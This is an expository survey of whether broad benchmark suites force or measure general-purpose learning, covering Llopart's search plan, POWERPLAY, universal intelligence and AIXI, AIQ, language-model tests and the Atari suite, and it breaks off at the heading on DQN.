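# Benchmark suites as a measure of general AI capability: would broad task coverage force general learning?

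## The argument and its assumptions

A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of tasks with rules for scoring them. The tasks might be video games, exam questions or programming problems, and whoever runs the suite usually combines the results into one score to compare AI systems. A suite made of one narrow kind of task shows how well a system does that kind of task, while a broad suite seems to show something more general. A program could in principle do well on many different tasks by storing a separate solution to each, but separate solutions take up space, and a program that has to be short may not have room for them. Some researchers conclude that a short program with a high score on a wide enough suite has to be a general-purpose learning algorithm, meaning a procedure that improves with experience on a wide range of tasks, including kinds that nobody built or selected it for.

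Baum (2008), in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, applied this reasoning to evolution, arguing that a concise genome that solves a vast number of problems ends up as a hierarchy of modules that can quickly produce programs for new problems. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) applies it to machine learning and considers when training will produce a program that itself searches for good actions. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, briefly restates it: as training environments become more varied, encoding the right behaviour directly would take exponentially more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than a compact algorithm that works the behaviour out.

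The argument involves two claims. The selection claim is that optimising for a broad suite, with a penalty on complexity, yields a general-purpose learning algorithm. The measurement claim is that a high score on a broad suite shows that a system is generally capable, however its builders produced it. One can hold without the other. For example, a suite might be an excellent target for a search but still give a misleading score for a system whose builders had trained it on the suite's answers.

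### Learners, solutions and length

In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2011) formally distinguishes a learning algorithm from what it learns. A learner is a map from a set of training examples to a hypothesis, which is itself a function from inputs to answers. In his example of recognising Mary's face, the training examples are labelled pictures, the hypothesis is a function that takes any picture and returns yes or no, and the learner is the procedure that turns the pictures into that function. The hypothesis is the learned solution, and it is task-specific if it handles one task, or one narrow kind of task, and helps with no other.

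A score normally measures the quality of solutions. Two chess programs can earn the same score even if one taught itself to play and a programmer wrote the other by hand. The argument from breadth uses the quality of the solutions to infer the nature of whatever produced them, and the length of the task list is supposed to justify that inference.

The description length of a program is the number of bits needed to write it down. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program for it. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so in practice people have to use a stand-in such as file size. Length also depends on the language. If a language has a built-in command for playing chess, a chess program in it takes a few bytes. The shortest programs for the same task in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most the length of a translator from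 one language to the other. That difference is negligible for very long programs but may not be for a program of a few hundred kilobytes.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses a maze to illustrate why selecting for short programs might favour generality. A program that lists every turn through one long, complicated maze is itself long, while a program that searches for a way through any maze is fairly short. A process that selects for short programs might therefore produce a solver for all mazes, even if it tested programs on only one. In this example, the selection comes from a complexity penalty, a term in the objective that lowers the score of longer or more complex programs.

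### Llopart's proposal

Martí Llopart turned the argument into a research plan. His essay is undated, but a longer version, Llopart, in *How to develop safe superintelligence*, cites a web page that he consulted in November 2021. He starts from the complaint that machine learning has too little theory to design a general learning algorithm from first principles. The only way to know whether one algorithm is better than another would be to try both on every possible learning task, and nobody can do that. So he lets a suite stand in for all tasks. Llopart, in *One possible approach to develop the best possible general learning algorithm*, sets out seven steps:

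1. Assemble a suite of learning tasks varied enough to represent all learning tasks. As a starting point he suggests 57 Atari games plus chess, go and shogi, on which DeepMind's MuZero program had already outperformed humans.
2. Record three facts about the best program so far: the hardware and software it ran on, the time it took to reach superhuman performance on the suite, and the size of the file that encodes the learning algorithm.
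3. Build a generator of programs out of basic logical and mathematical operations, with as many operations as possible. His model is AutoML-Zero, a Google project that evolved learning algorithms from such operations.
4. Search, by evolution or by another method, for a program that reaches superhuman performance on the same hardware in no more time and with a file no larger. At least one of the two figures has to improve.
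5. Test the new program and the old one on games outside the suite.
6. Let the new program run the search itself, many times over, and see whether it finds its equal or its better substantially sooner than evolution did.
7. If it does, make it both the searcher and the new record to beat, and start again.

The argument depends on the size limit in step 4. Llopart's reason for the limit is that "the simpler the algorithm, the less information it has encoded", and he takes this to ensure that the algorithm is not specific to any task. That claim is too strong, because a perfect player of tic-tac-toe needs only a few simple rules, and those rules are no use for anything else. A size limit cannot rule out a short solution that is specific to one task. At most, it can make it hard to fit a large number of such solutions into one algorithm, which is why the plan also needs a broad suite.

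The time limit and the size limit in step 4 can also conflict. A program with some chess knowledge built in will reach superhuman chess sooner than one that has to discover everything, which helps it meet the time limit, but the built-in knowledge makes the program larger, which makes the size limit harder to meet. *Risks from Learned Optimization* makes the related conjecture that, among learned programs, a penalty on length favours those that search for their answers, while a penalty on running time favours those with answers worked out in advance.

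Step 5 is a sensible concession. Llopart wants the unseen games in order to find out whether the new program is a better general learner or "just performs better at learning the benchmark". He would not need this test if a high score and a small file settled the question, so his own plan treats the selection claim as a hypothesis to test in every round. An unseen task is one that played no part in building, training or selecting the system. Once a set of games has been used to choose which program survives to the next round, those games are no longer unseen, so the loop in step 7 needs new ones each time.

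### An earlier formal version

Llopart treats time and file size as two separate hurdles. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, had already put both into one formula. POWERPLAY is a scheme for a system that invents its own tasks. At each step it looks for a new task together with a change to its current solver, such that the changed solver can do the new task and the old one could not. In one variant a cost decides which changes to keep:

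Cost = L(s) + α · Σ [t′(T) − r(T)]

Here s is the solver, written as a string of L(s) bits, and the sum Σ runs over every task T in the set so far. t′(T) is the time s needs to solve T, or a fixed maximum, t_max, if s cannot solve it. r(T) is the reward for solving T. The reward is a constant, r_new, for a task that the system invented and could not solve before, and the user chooses the reward for a task from outside. The positive number α sets how bits are weighed against time. Schmidhuber wants r_new to be larger than t_max, so that a newly solved task always adds a negative amount to the sum. The system keeps a changed solver only if the cost over all tasks, including the new one, falls by more than a small margin ε.

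Under this formula, a complexity penalty discourages task-specific code but does not rule it out. Suppose the system adds a module of ℓ bits that solves one new task in time t and does nothing else. If an unsolved task earns no reward, the task contributed α·t_max to the total before the change. Afterwards it contributes α·(t − r_new), and the module's length adds ℓ. The change is accepted whenever ℓ is less than α·(t_max − t + r_new) − ε. The formula favors general code only where that code gives a lower total.

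Schmidhuber recognises that the system could keep inventing trivial tasks for ever and give each one an unused part of the solver. He answers that the storage on a real machine eventually fills up, and from then on the system has to compress, so that one short piece of code serves several tasks. He expects compression to start much earlier on many architectures, because a task that existing code can partly solve is often easier to find. The paper also describes a simple set-up in which every task number calls its own new sub-program, and he notes that this gives no immediate generalisation across tasks.

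If the solver is a neural network, s encodes its weights, so L(s) includes whatever the network has learned. Llopart, by contrast, measures only the file of the learning algorithm, excluding what it later learns.

### A break-even calculation

A general learner can take less space than a set of separate solutions once there are enough tasks. In an example with invented figures, each separate solution takes 40 kB, while a general learner takes 400 kB plus 4 kB per task for whatever it must still store about each one. For n tasks, the separate solutions take 40n kB and the learner takes 400 + 4n kB. At 11 tasks the separate solutions are still shorter, at 440 kB against 444 kB. At 12 tasks the learner is shorter, at 448 kB against 480 kB, and the gap widens by 36 kB with every further task.

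Even in this form, its most persuasive so far, the selection claim leaves out a third option, which is a portfolio of specialised methods with a rule that picks one for each task. Suppose the tasks fall into K kinds, with one 60 kB specialist for each kind and again 4 kB per task, which can include the entry that specifies which specialist to use. The portfolio then takes 60K + 4n kB, while the learner takes 400 + 4n kB. Since both totals include 4n, the portfolio is shorter whenever 60K is less than 400, or K is 6 or less, regardless of the number of tasks.

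| Tasks | Separate solutions | General learner | Portfolio, 3 kinds | Portfolio, 6 kinds | Portfolio, 7 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 440 kB | 444 kB | 224 kB | 404 kB | 464 kB |
| 12 | 480 kB | 448 kB | 228 kB | 408 kB | 468 kB |
| 100 | 4,000 kB | 800 kB | 580 kB | 760 kB | 820 kB |
| 1,000 | 40,000 kB | 4,400 kB | 4,180 kB | 4,360 kB | 4,420 kB |

The portfolio is ahead on a thousand tasks of six kinds, but the learner is ahead on just twelve tasks of seven kinds, so the number of kinds determines which is ahead, regardless of the number of tasks. This result depends on the specialists and the learner both needing 4 kB per task. If the specialists needed only 3 kB, a portfolio for 20 kinds would start far behind the learner but overtake it after 800 tasks, and adding more tasks would favor the portfolio over the general learner.

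A portfolio of narrow methods is a serious alternative to general learning, and some people think human intelligence works this way. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an exploratory blog post, contrasts a compact hypothesis, on which one non-composite method handles all the problems that matter, with an ensemble hypothesis, on which general intelligence is a collection of many narrow methods. Its author leans towards the ensemble, mainly because of evidence from the brain. Some people lose the ability to tell faces apart but can still tell objects apart, and very rarely the reverse happens, which suggests that the brain has separate machinery for the two tasks. The author is unsure, however, and points out that evolution may have had no route from an ensemble to a compact design.

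A commenter on that post distinguished three kinds of system. The first applies one process to everything, the second has a fixed stock of specialists and little ability to go beyond them, and the third builds new specialists as new kinds of task come along. The third kind looks like an ensemble internally, but it meets the definition of a general-purpose learning algorithm because it learns new kinds of task. Only the second kind is a counterexample to the selection claim. The second and third kinds may be indistinguishable on the suite, and the difference appears when a new kind of task arrives.

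### The four conditions

Changing the numbers in the example shows that the selection claim holds only under four conditions. Each condition rules out one way the general learner could lose.

**Coverage.** The suite has to contain many distinct kinds of task. With six kinds or fewer the portfolio wins, however many tasks there are. *Risks from Learned Optimization* reaches a similar dependence from another direction, with a toy model of training. An environment has N instances, each needing a completely different policy. Training has a budget P of optimisation, measured in bits, and can spend it in two ways: tuning the program's behaviour directly, which spreads the effort over all N instances, or building into the program an ability to do x bits of optimisation for itself, which costs f(x) to build but is then available in full on every instance. Training picks the x that maximises

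(P − f(x)) / N + x

If P = 100 and f(x) = x², again only for illustration, the best x is N/2, as long as the budget allows it. With 2 instances, the best x is 1 and nearly all of the budget goes into tuning. With 20 instances, it is 10 and the whole budget goes into the built-in optimiser.

According to a footnote to the model, N is vague because an environment can be divided into instances at several levels. One environment may keep the same high-level features and vary every detail, while another may have two families of instances, alike within each family and different across them. It is unclear which has the larger N. K has the same problem in the portfolio example. Two tasks are of the same kind if one specialist can handle both with little extra effort, but a list of task names doesn't show whether that is true, so the maker of a suite has to guess how many kinds of task it contains.

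Coverage can also matter less than the example suggests. The single maze was enough because its solution was so long. With the figures above, one task would favour the general learner if its separate solution took more than 404 kB and no specialist solved it in less space.

**The tasks must share structure** that a general learner can exploit. If they share none, the learner saves nothing on any of them, so its length is 400 + 40n kB, always 400 kB more than the separate solutions. *Risks from Learned Optimization* contrasts chess, go and shogi, where one guided search strategy does well from every position, with training a classifier on random noise, where there is nothing to compress. Schmidhuber likewise grants that one can design outside tasks that POWERPLAY's self-taught skills don't help with. Baum attributes the possibility of understanding entirely to the natural world's concise underlying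 structure.

Baxter's theory makes the assumption explicit. His learner faces an environment, which is a probability distribution over related tasks. The learner draws several tasks at random and chooses a bias, a restricted set of candidate solutions, that works for all of them. His main theorem gives a number of tasks, and of examples per task, sufficient for the same bias to work on new tasks with high probability. *Learning Model Bias* (2019), a shorter statement of the theory, adds that learning n tasks together can reduce the number of examples needed for each task by a factor of anywhere from 1 (no reduction) to n, at least in its worst-case analysis.

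The theorem supports the link between shortness and generality. The number of tasks that suffices grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different biases available to the learner. If each bias has to fit into b bits, that logarithm grows at most in proportion to b, so shorter programs need fewer tasks. For a learner of 400 kB, with an allowed gap of 0.1 between its average loss on the training tasks and on new ones, the bound is about 57 billion tasks. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer tasks may be enough in practice, but the bound is still vastly larger than the 12 tasks at which the learner becomes shorter.

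The guarantee also has limits that matter for the measurement claim. It covers only new tasks from the same distribution, and only on average. Baxter notes that really bad results on some tasks remain possible, although he can bound how often they occur. The guarantee further assumes that tasks are drawn at random. People who assemble a suite choose tasks that are easy to score, interesting or already available, so a good average over those tasks doesn't guarantee good results on tasks in general.

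The objective must penalize everything task-specific. Suppose that 38 of the 40 kB in each separate solution sit in a library that nobody counts. The separate solutions then appear to take only 2 kB per task, and they beat the learner however many tasks there are. Llopart's generator may have the same problem, since he wants as many operations as possible and the file size does not include them. Leaving out basic arithmetic hides little task-specific content, but leaving out richer operations could hide a good deal.

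A loose size limit is nearly as bad as none. With 12 tasks and a limit of 500 kB, the separate solutions pass at 480 kB and the learner passes at 448 kB. Baum regards inadequate constraint as a common flaw in AI research, because a system that can add knowledge too easily will memorise its examples. Published benchmark scores seldom come with a size limit, so the claim that they measure general capability has to rest on something else, usually unseen tasks.

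**Search.** The short general program must exist, and the search must also find it. In the example, a search that has reached 12 separate solutions, at 480 kB, might have to write most of a 400 kB learner before it could delete any of them. It would pass through programs of up to 880 kB that score no better, and a length penalty would count against each of them. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls this problem reachability. Most training methods improve a program by small local steps, so they need a path to the general program along which performance rises more or less steadily, but a learning procedure may give no benefit until a large part of it is in place.

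Baum is more pessimistic about automatic search than Llopart. He cites results in learning theory that finding the most concise representation is NP-hard in any interesting case, so with every known method, running times become impractical as the problem grows. He says evolution managed it by going through some 10⁴⁴ creatures, and he calls direct attempts to simulate evolution hopeless. He proposes that human designers guide the search instead. Llopart takes the early success of AutoML-Zero as a reason to expect much more from automatic search.

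Each condition can fail while the others hold. For example, a suite can be broad but carry no penalty, or a strict penalty can guide a search that never gets near the general program. A high score alone does not show which conditions held, so anyone assessing a suite, or an experiment offered as evidence for the argument, needs to identify which condition it tests.

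## The universal intelligence measure: all computable environments, weighted by simplicity

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines a measure of machine intelligence that includes every task a computer could set, which avoids the need to guess how many kinds of task a benchmark suite contains. The measure therefore has complete coverage, one of the four conditions for the selection claim. Practical tests can only approximate it, because it has infinitely many tasks and depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. It is still useful for judging the argument from breadth, because any difficulty that remains when coverage is complete must have another cause.

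### The formula

Legg and Hutter start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. Chess fits this format, with a reward for winning, and so does an exam paper. (An environment here is a single task, whereas in Baxter's theory the word means a distribution over many tasks.) The universal intelligence of an agent π is

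Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum Σ runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, including random ones, in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, measured on a reference machine, which is a universal computer chosen in advance. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)).

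Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, pressing the same one of two buttons always earns a reward. In the second, the agent earns a reward only when it presses a different button from last time. The third is chess. The figures below are illustrative, and the rules of chess would take far more than 12 bits.

| Environment | K(μ) | Weight | Chess program's reward | General learner's reward |
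|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Alternate the buttons | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Plain average | | | 0.533 | 0.500 |
| Weighted sum, Υ | | | 0.0237 | 0.0594 |

The chess program scores slightly higher on a plain average, but the general learner's weighted sum is 2.5 times as high. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic learner. This learner keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, picks the best one 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. It scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

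### The agent's own length

The formula weights environments by simplicity. It ignores the agent's length, and the definition doesn't limit how the agent works internally. The selection claim needs a penalty on the program being selected. In the example, a portfolio of three perfect specialists, with a rule that recognised each game immediately, would score 0.0784 and beat the general learner, however long the portfolio's code was.

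The measure includes infinitely many environments, so no finite portfolio can hold a separate specialist for each. But the weights have a finite sum, so some finite set of environments accounts for nearly all of the total weight, and specialists for that set could earn nearly all of the available score.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an extreme case involving AIXI, Hutter's theoretical optimal agent. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its history, weights each by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It has the highest possible universal intelligence, but no computer can run it. A lookup table that stores AIXI's actions for the first k steps can score arbitrarily close to AIXI if k is large enough. The paper's version of the measure gives later rewards less and less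 weight, so actions after step k barely affect the score.

With ten possible percepts (combinations of observation and reward) and 20 steps, such a table could need more than 10^19 entries. A complexity penalty on the agent would rule it out, but the measure doesn't include one. Selecting for Υ alone could therefore produce such a table, even with complete coverage of computable environments.

The measurement claim is easier to defend. For k steps the table behaves exactly as AIXI would, even adapting to what it observes in the same way, so its high score correctly describes its behaviour. Legg and Hutter point out that any agent with a very high Υ must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, whether or not we call that intelligence. If this is exactly what general capability means, the measurement claim is true almost by definition. Under François Chollet's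 alternative definition, which is based on how efficiently a system learns new tasks, a system would not get full credit for answers its builders had stored in it.

### Why the tasks need unequal weights

The measure could not reward generality if it weighted all environments equally. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. Roughly, if all possible problems are equally likely, every method does equally well on average.

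For example, suppose the task is to predict the third bit of a three-bit sequence from the first two. There are eight possible sequences. A method that predicts the second bit will repeat is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and a method that predicts it will change is right for the other four. Every other rule also gets four out of eight, because each pair of opening bits is followed by 0 in one sequence and 1 in another. The first two bits therefore carry no information about the third, so it is impossible to learn from them.

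Now suppose the two simplest sequences, 000 and 111, each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six have 1/12 each. The repeating method is then right two thirds of the time and the contrary method one third. The repeating method is now better only because the sequences are no longer equally likely.

Anyone who builds a suite that rewards generality therefore assumes a non-uniform distribution of tasks, whether or not they say so. Legg and Hutter could not use equal weights, because a finite total can't be divided evenly among infinitely many environments. They also exclude environments that no computer can simulate, partly because most of those would have little structure for an agent to learn from.

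Their case for favouring simple environments rests on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. That nearly everyone would call 10 the intelligent answer is good evidence about what people mean by intelligence, but weaker evidence about which tasks an agent will meet. Baum's premise that the natural world has a concise underlying structure would help to strengthen the evidence about tasks.

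Occam's razor can fail in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" At first, answering yes wins the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but this time the man shoots him for it. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and survived. The weighting deals with such cases on average, because a game with a hidden exception in round 13 normally takes a longer program than the same game without one, and so counts for less.

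Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. An environment with elaborate rules could still give the maximum reward whatever the agent did. It would have a small weight even though it would be easy for every agent.

### The choice of reference machine

The reference machine determines how much longer the program for the man with the gun has to be. On a machine with a built-in command for that game, the program would be short and the game's weight large. Legg and Hutter regard this dependence as slight because a program that translates between two reasonable machines is short. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a ten-bit difference can change the weight by a factor of 1,024.

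In the three-environment example, suppose a new reference machine has chess built in. Chess now takes 3 bits to describe, and each button game takes one bit more than before. The chess program scores 0.137 and the general learner 0.042, so the ranking reverses although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter show that the damage can be much worse. The choice of machine matters little for pure prediction, because a predictor sees the right answer after every guess, and switching machines changes the bound on its mistakes only by a constant. But an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so it may never discover that an untried action was better.

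Their construction uses this difference. It starts with any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, and defines a trap environment for that policy. The trap behaves exactly like the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first departure, it gives zero reward forever. The construction then uses a reference machine on which the trap has a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture has only ε/2, where ε is a small number.

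With ε = 0.01, AIXI on this machine starts out about 99% confident that it is in the trap. Departing from the policy then has an expected reward of at most 0.0099, so AIXI follows the policy whenever the policy's expected reward is above 0.01. While it does, the trap and the ordinary mixture produce identical observations, so its confidence in the trap never falls. If the policy is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI will be right a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

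The choice of machine affects scores on the measure just as drastically. AIXI built on a bad machine can score close to the minimum on a measure that uses an ordinary one. An unchanged AIXI also scores nearly zero if the measure gives almost all its weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to minimum reward forever and any other first action leads to maximum reward forever. Agents that start with a different action then score nearly 1. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores nearly the maximum under some choice of machine.

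Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that these machines are unnatural, but a natural machine is hard to define. They report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define one from the lengths of the programs universal machines use to simulate each other, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. If we instead required a short translator to and from some standard machine, we would still have to choose the standard machine. The requirement might also fail to exclude the trap machine, which needs at most 7 extra bits to run the ordinary one when ε = 0.01.

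Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, offer a different defence. They expect very powerful agents such as AIXI to score well on any reference machine if they can train on sample environments before the test. This is compatible with the later proofs, in which AIXI has no such training, because training should reveal a trap that carries most of the weight. But training also changes what the score means, because the agent has learned the test's distribution of tasks in advance.

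### Simple environments and the sum

Even on an ordinary machine, the weighting makes the simplest environments account for most of the sum. In the original example, the easiest game supplies 79% of the chess program's score and 84% of the general learner's. Playing chess perfectly adds no more to the score than improving by 0.004 in the first button game. An agent that did well in a great many very simple environments could have a high Υ without being able to do anything people find impressive.

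*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) compares two agents without summing rewards across environments. It instead treats environments as voters, each voting for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie. With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that any rule meeting two plausible fairness requirements makes one voter a dictator, so a single environment would settle every comparison. Alexander proves that no single environment is good enough for that. For any agent, another agent can earn the same total reward in that environment by ignoring all its observations and replaying the first agent's actions from a fixed list.

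When infinitely many environments vote on which agent is more intelligent, some voting rules let no single environment dictate the result. These rules use a free ultrafilter, which determines which sets of environments can win the vote and never lets a finite set win. The simplest million environments could all favour one agent and still lose, so the simplest environments do not dominate the result as they do in Υ. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can write down a specific one. The method also ranks agents without measuring how far apart they are, and it is no more practical for testing than Υ.

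### AIQ, a version that runs

Legg and Veness turned the measure into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoid computing Kolmogorov complexity by drawing environments at random. Their reference machine runs an extended version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. To make an environment, they pick symbols at random until the symbol that ends a program comes up. This makes long programs rare, so the test can average over the sample without further weighting.

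Each program reads the agent's recent actions, then writes a reward between −100 and +100 followed by an observation. The test discards programs that run for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, never read input, or never write output. It runs every program twice, once with the sign of the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

Six agents took the test. After 100,000 cycles of interaction per environment, their order from lowest to highest was:

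1. Random, which chooses actions at random.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations.
3. Q(0), a standard learning method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation.
4. Q(λ), a more general form of the same method.
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

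Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly, while the other agents kept their places. The results changed little with 2, 10 or 20 tape symbols instead of 5, or when the reward and the observation swapped places on the output tape. This is some evidence that an ordinary reference machine gives sensible rankings, but Legg and Veness call it one data point, and all these machines are variants of one small language.

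The test also eases the worry about trivial environments. Programs under five symbols were not very interesting, and those of ten or fewer made up almost 40% of the distribution. But a substantial share had 20 or more, and by about 30 symbols, many environments looked incomprehensible to the authors.

The ranking is incomplete evidence for the measurement claim because every agent except Random was some kind of learner. None was a portfolio of specialists or a large table of stored answers, so the experiment did not include the kind of system that might score well without being general. The researchers also chose the best settings for most of the learners by running them on the test, so the test's distribution of tasks was not entirely new to those learners.

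People might do badly on a test like this. Legg and Hutter speculate that human universal intelligence may not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the senses. Legg and Veness describe a related test by another group in which people did no better than simple Q-learning. They suspect that the test's random patterns suited algorithms better than people. If so, the choice of environments again determined which kind of ability the test measured.

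### Tests of language models

Two projects from 2026 apply the same theory to language models. Both use algorithmic probability, which treats a sequence as more likely when a larger number of short programs produce it. The projects share two authors, Luan Ozelim and Hector Zenil, so they are not independent evidence.

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, a paper in *Nature Communications*, gave models 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula to reproduce each one. They sorted correct answers into three classes. A print answer copies the sequence out, an ordinal answer lists the positions of the 1s, and the remaining correct answers count as real models of the sequence. The score is

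φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁ is the share of real models, ρ₂ of ordinal answers and ρ₃ of prints. Each δ is a factor between 0 and 1 that rises as the formula becomes simpler relative to the sequence. The authors estimate simplicity with two methods of their own, which run very large numbers of small programs and piece the results together for longer sequences.

The best language model, ChatGPT-4.5, scored 0.042 out of 1, and all of its score came from ordinal answers. Three models that printed every sequence scored 0.008. Newer models, including ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, scored zero because every formula they gave was wrong. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models often do worse than earlier ones and that current models are far from general intelligence.

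The scores only weakly support so broad a conclusion. A joint entry for AIXI and the authors' own two methods tops the table with a perfect score, which it gets "by design". AIXI cannot be run, and the other two methods are also used to measure simplicity. The penalty for printing the sequence is questionable too. A short sequence with little pattern may have no description shorter than itself, in which case printing it is the right answer under the theory. A model that attempts a real formula and fails scores lower than one that copies the sequence, so a fall from 0.008 to zero might reflect a change in what models attempt.

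Models did much better on whole-number sequences. The authors attribute this to memory of well-known sequences and restrict the main test to binary ones. This is reasonable because recalling a formula is little evidence of learning. But whole-number sequences may also have patterns that are easier to express as formulas, and the comparison does not rule this out. The authors acknowledge that a system could excel on their test and still lack common sense or social intelligence.

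Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, replace estimates with an exact calculation. They define a tiny universal machine called F, which has five instructions, and list all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions. From these they compute the exact probability of each answer, given the examples shown so far and a preference for short programs. The test covers in-context learning, meaning learning from examples in a model's input with no change to its weights. In one part, a model gets up to eight input-output pairs from a hidden program and predicts the output for a new input. In the other, it predicts a program's output one symbol at a time.

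The main score compares the model's probabilities with the exact ones. A perfect match scores 1, the worst possible predictor scores 0, and a predictor that treats 0, 1 and "end" as equally likely scores 0.5. Of the 46 models whose probabilities were available, 45 scored below 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.33, even though it got 86% of its answers right. Accuracy and this score were not significantly correlated across the models.

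A model can learn from the examples and still score low here, because the prompt describes them as the output of one fixed program but does not mention machine F or the preference for short programs. A model that started with different probabilities for programs would lose points even if it updated them perfectly. A fixed table of overall output frequencies, which makes no inference from the examples, scored 0.60 and beat every model, although Ozelim and Zenil had to build it from the exact answers.

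Task selection also affected the score. The authors left out very short outputs, so the exact calculation overestimated how often sequences would end. When it put the probability of an ending at 50% or more, the sequence ended only 20% of the time, and the models' average estimate of 24% was closer. When the authors ignored endings and scored only the choice between 0 and 1, 69 of 80 runs still fell below the matching baseline.

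The choice of machine is again the largest source of uncertainty. A translator between F and some other small machine could be about as long as the longest programs in the list, so a different machine could change the exact probabilities considerably. Ozelim and Zenil therefore claim only that the models' predictions look more like those of a machine without loops than those of F.

Accuracy is easier to interpret, because each hidden program has a definite output. The models averaged 62% after eight examples, while the exact method was always right after five. For every two tasks the models newly solved, they got about one wrong that they had previously got right. Of their wrong answers, 41% copied an output from the examples. Yet the best models correctly answered 92% of the questions, which used small programs generated by exhaustive listing. That result is stronger evidence of in-context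 learning than the near-zero scores on *SuperARC* suggest.

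## Game suites: Atari and the General Video Game AI competition

Video games are a more practical source of test tasks than random programs, which can supply an endless range of tasks but few that resemble anything people do. Game designers try to make each game different, a computer can run the games quickly, and most of them keep score.

### The Atari suite

The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* to test general competence, meaning the ability to do well across many tasks without being tailored to any one of them. They wanted games that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent problems that come up in practice, and made by independent designers so that researchers' biases could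 not shape the tasks.

In every game, the program sees the screen as a grid of 160 by 210 pixels, picks one of 18 joystick actions and receives the change in score as its reward. Legg and Hutter's environments have the same format, but they cover everything a computer could simulate rather than a few dozen games.

Bellemare and colleagues wanted to catch methods that worked only on the games they were tuned on. They tuned their learning methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others, drawn at random from a list of 123 suitable titles. The split proved useful because DISCO, a method that tries to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the tuning games and much worse on the test games.

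The test games were unseen only in a limited sense, because an agent practised each one for 5,000 episodes before its score counted. The experiment tested whether one method could learn many games separately, and the results in 2012 were mixed. Learning agents beat simple baselines, such as random play, in 40 of the 55 games. In a few games, including Tennis, the best policy was not to play, because an agent could avoid losing points by never starting them.

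### Averages, medians and worst games

Later researchers settled on a standard set of 57 Atari games. Raw scores can't be averaged sensibly, because a strong score is a few hundred points in Bowling and over a hundred thousand in Alien. Researchers therefore usually convert each one to a human-normalised score:

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Normalized scores set random play at 0% and the human reference player at 100%, so they depend heavily on who that player is. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner who had never played Atari games, and they warned that the figures were not accurate human benchmarks. In Boxing the beginner scored −2, slightly below random play at −1, so any agent that did better than random would get a negative percentage.

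Their results also show that the choice of summary can change a ranking. The table applies the formula to four games and two of their methods, BASS and LSH. BASS records which colours appear in which parts of the screen, singly and in pairs. LSH gives similar codes to screens that look alike.

| Game | BASS | LSH |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1,160% | 835% |
| Zaxxon | 252% | 410% |
| Asterix | 172% | 211% |
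| H.E.R.O. | 107% | 58% |
| Mean | 423% | 379% |
| Median | 212% | 310% |
| Worst game | 107% | 58% |

BASS has the higher mean and the higher score on its worst game, while LSH has the higher median. BASS's lead on the mean comes entirely from Seaquest, where the beginner scored only 156 points against 108 for random play, so each extra point counts for about 2%. A mean can depend on a few enormous scores like this, and a median doesn't reflect how badly an agent fails on its weakest games. The score on the worst game is the most relevant to a claim of generality, although a single odd game can determine it.

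Comparisons between papers also need care. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues found that researchers were using very different evaluation methods on the same suite.

### From DQN to Agent57

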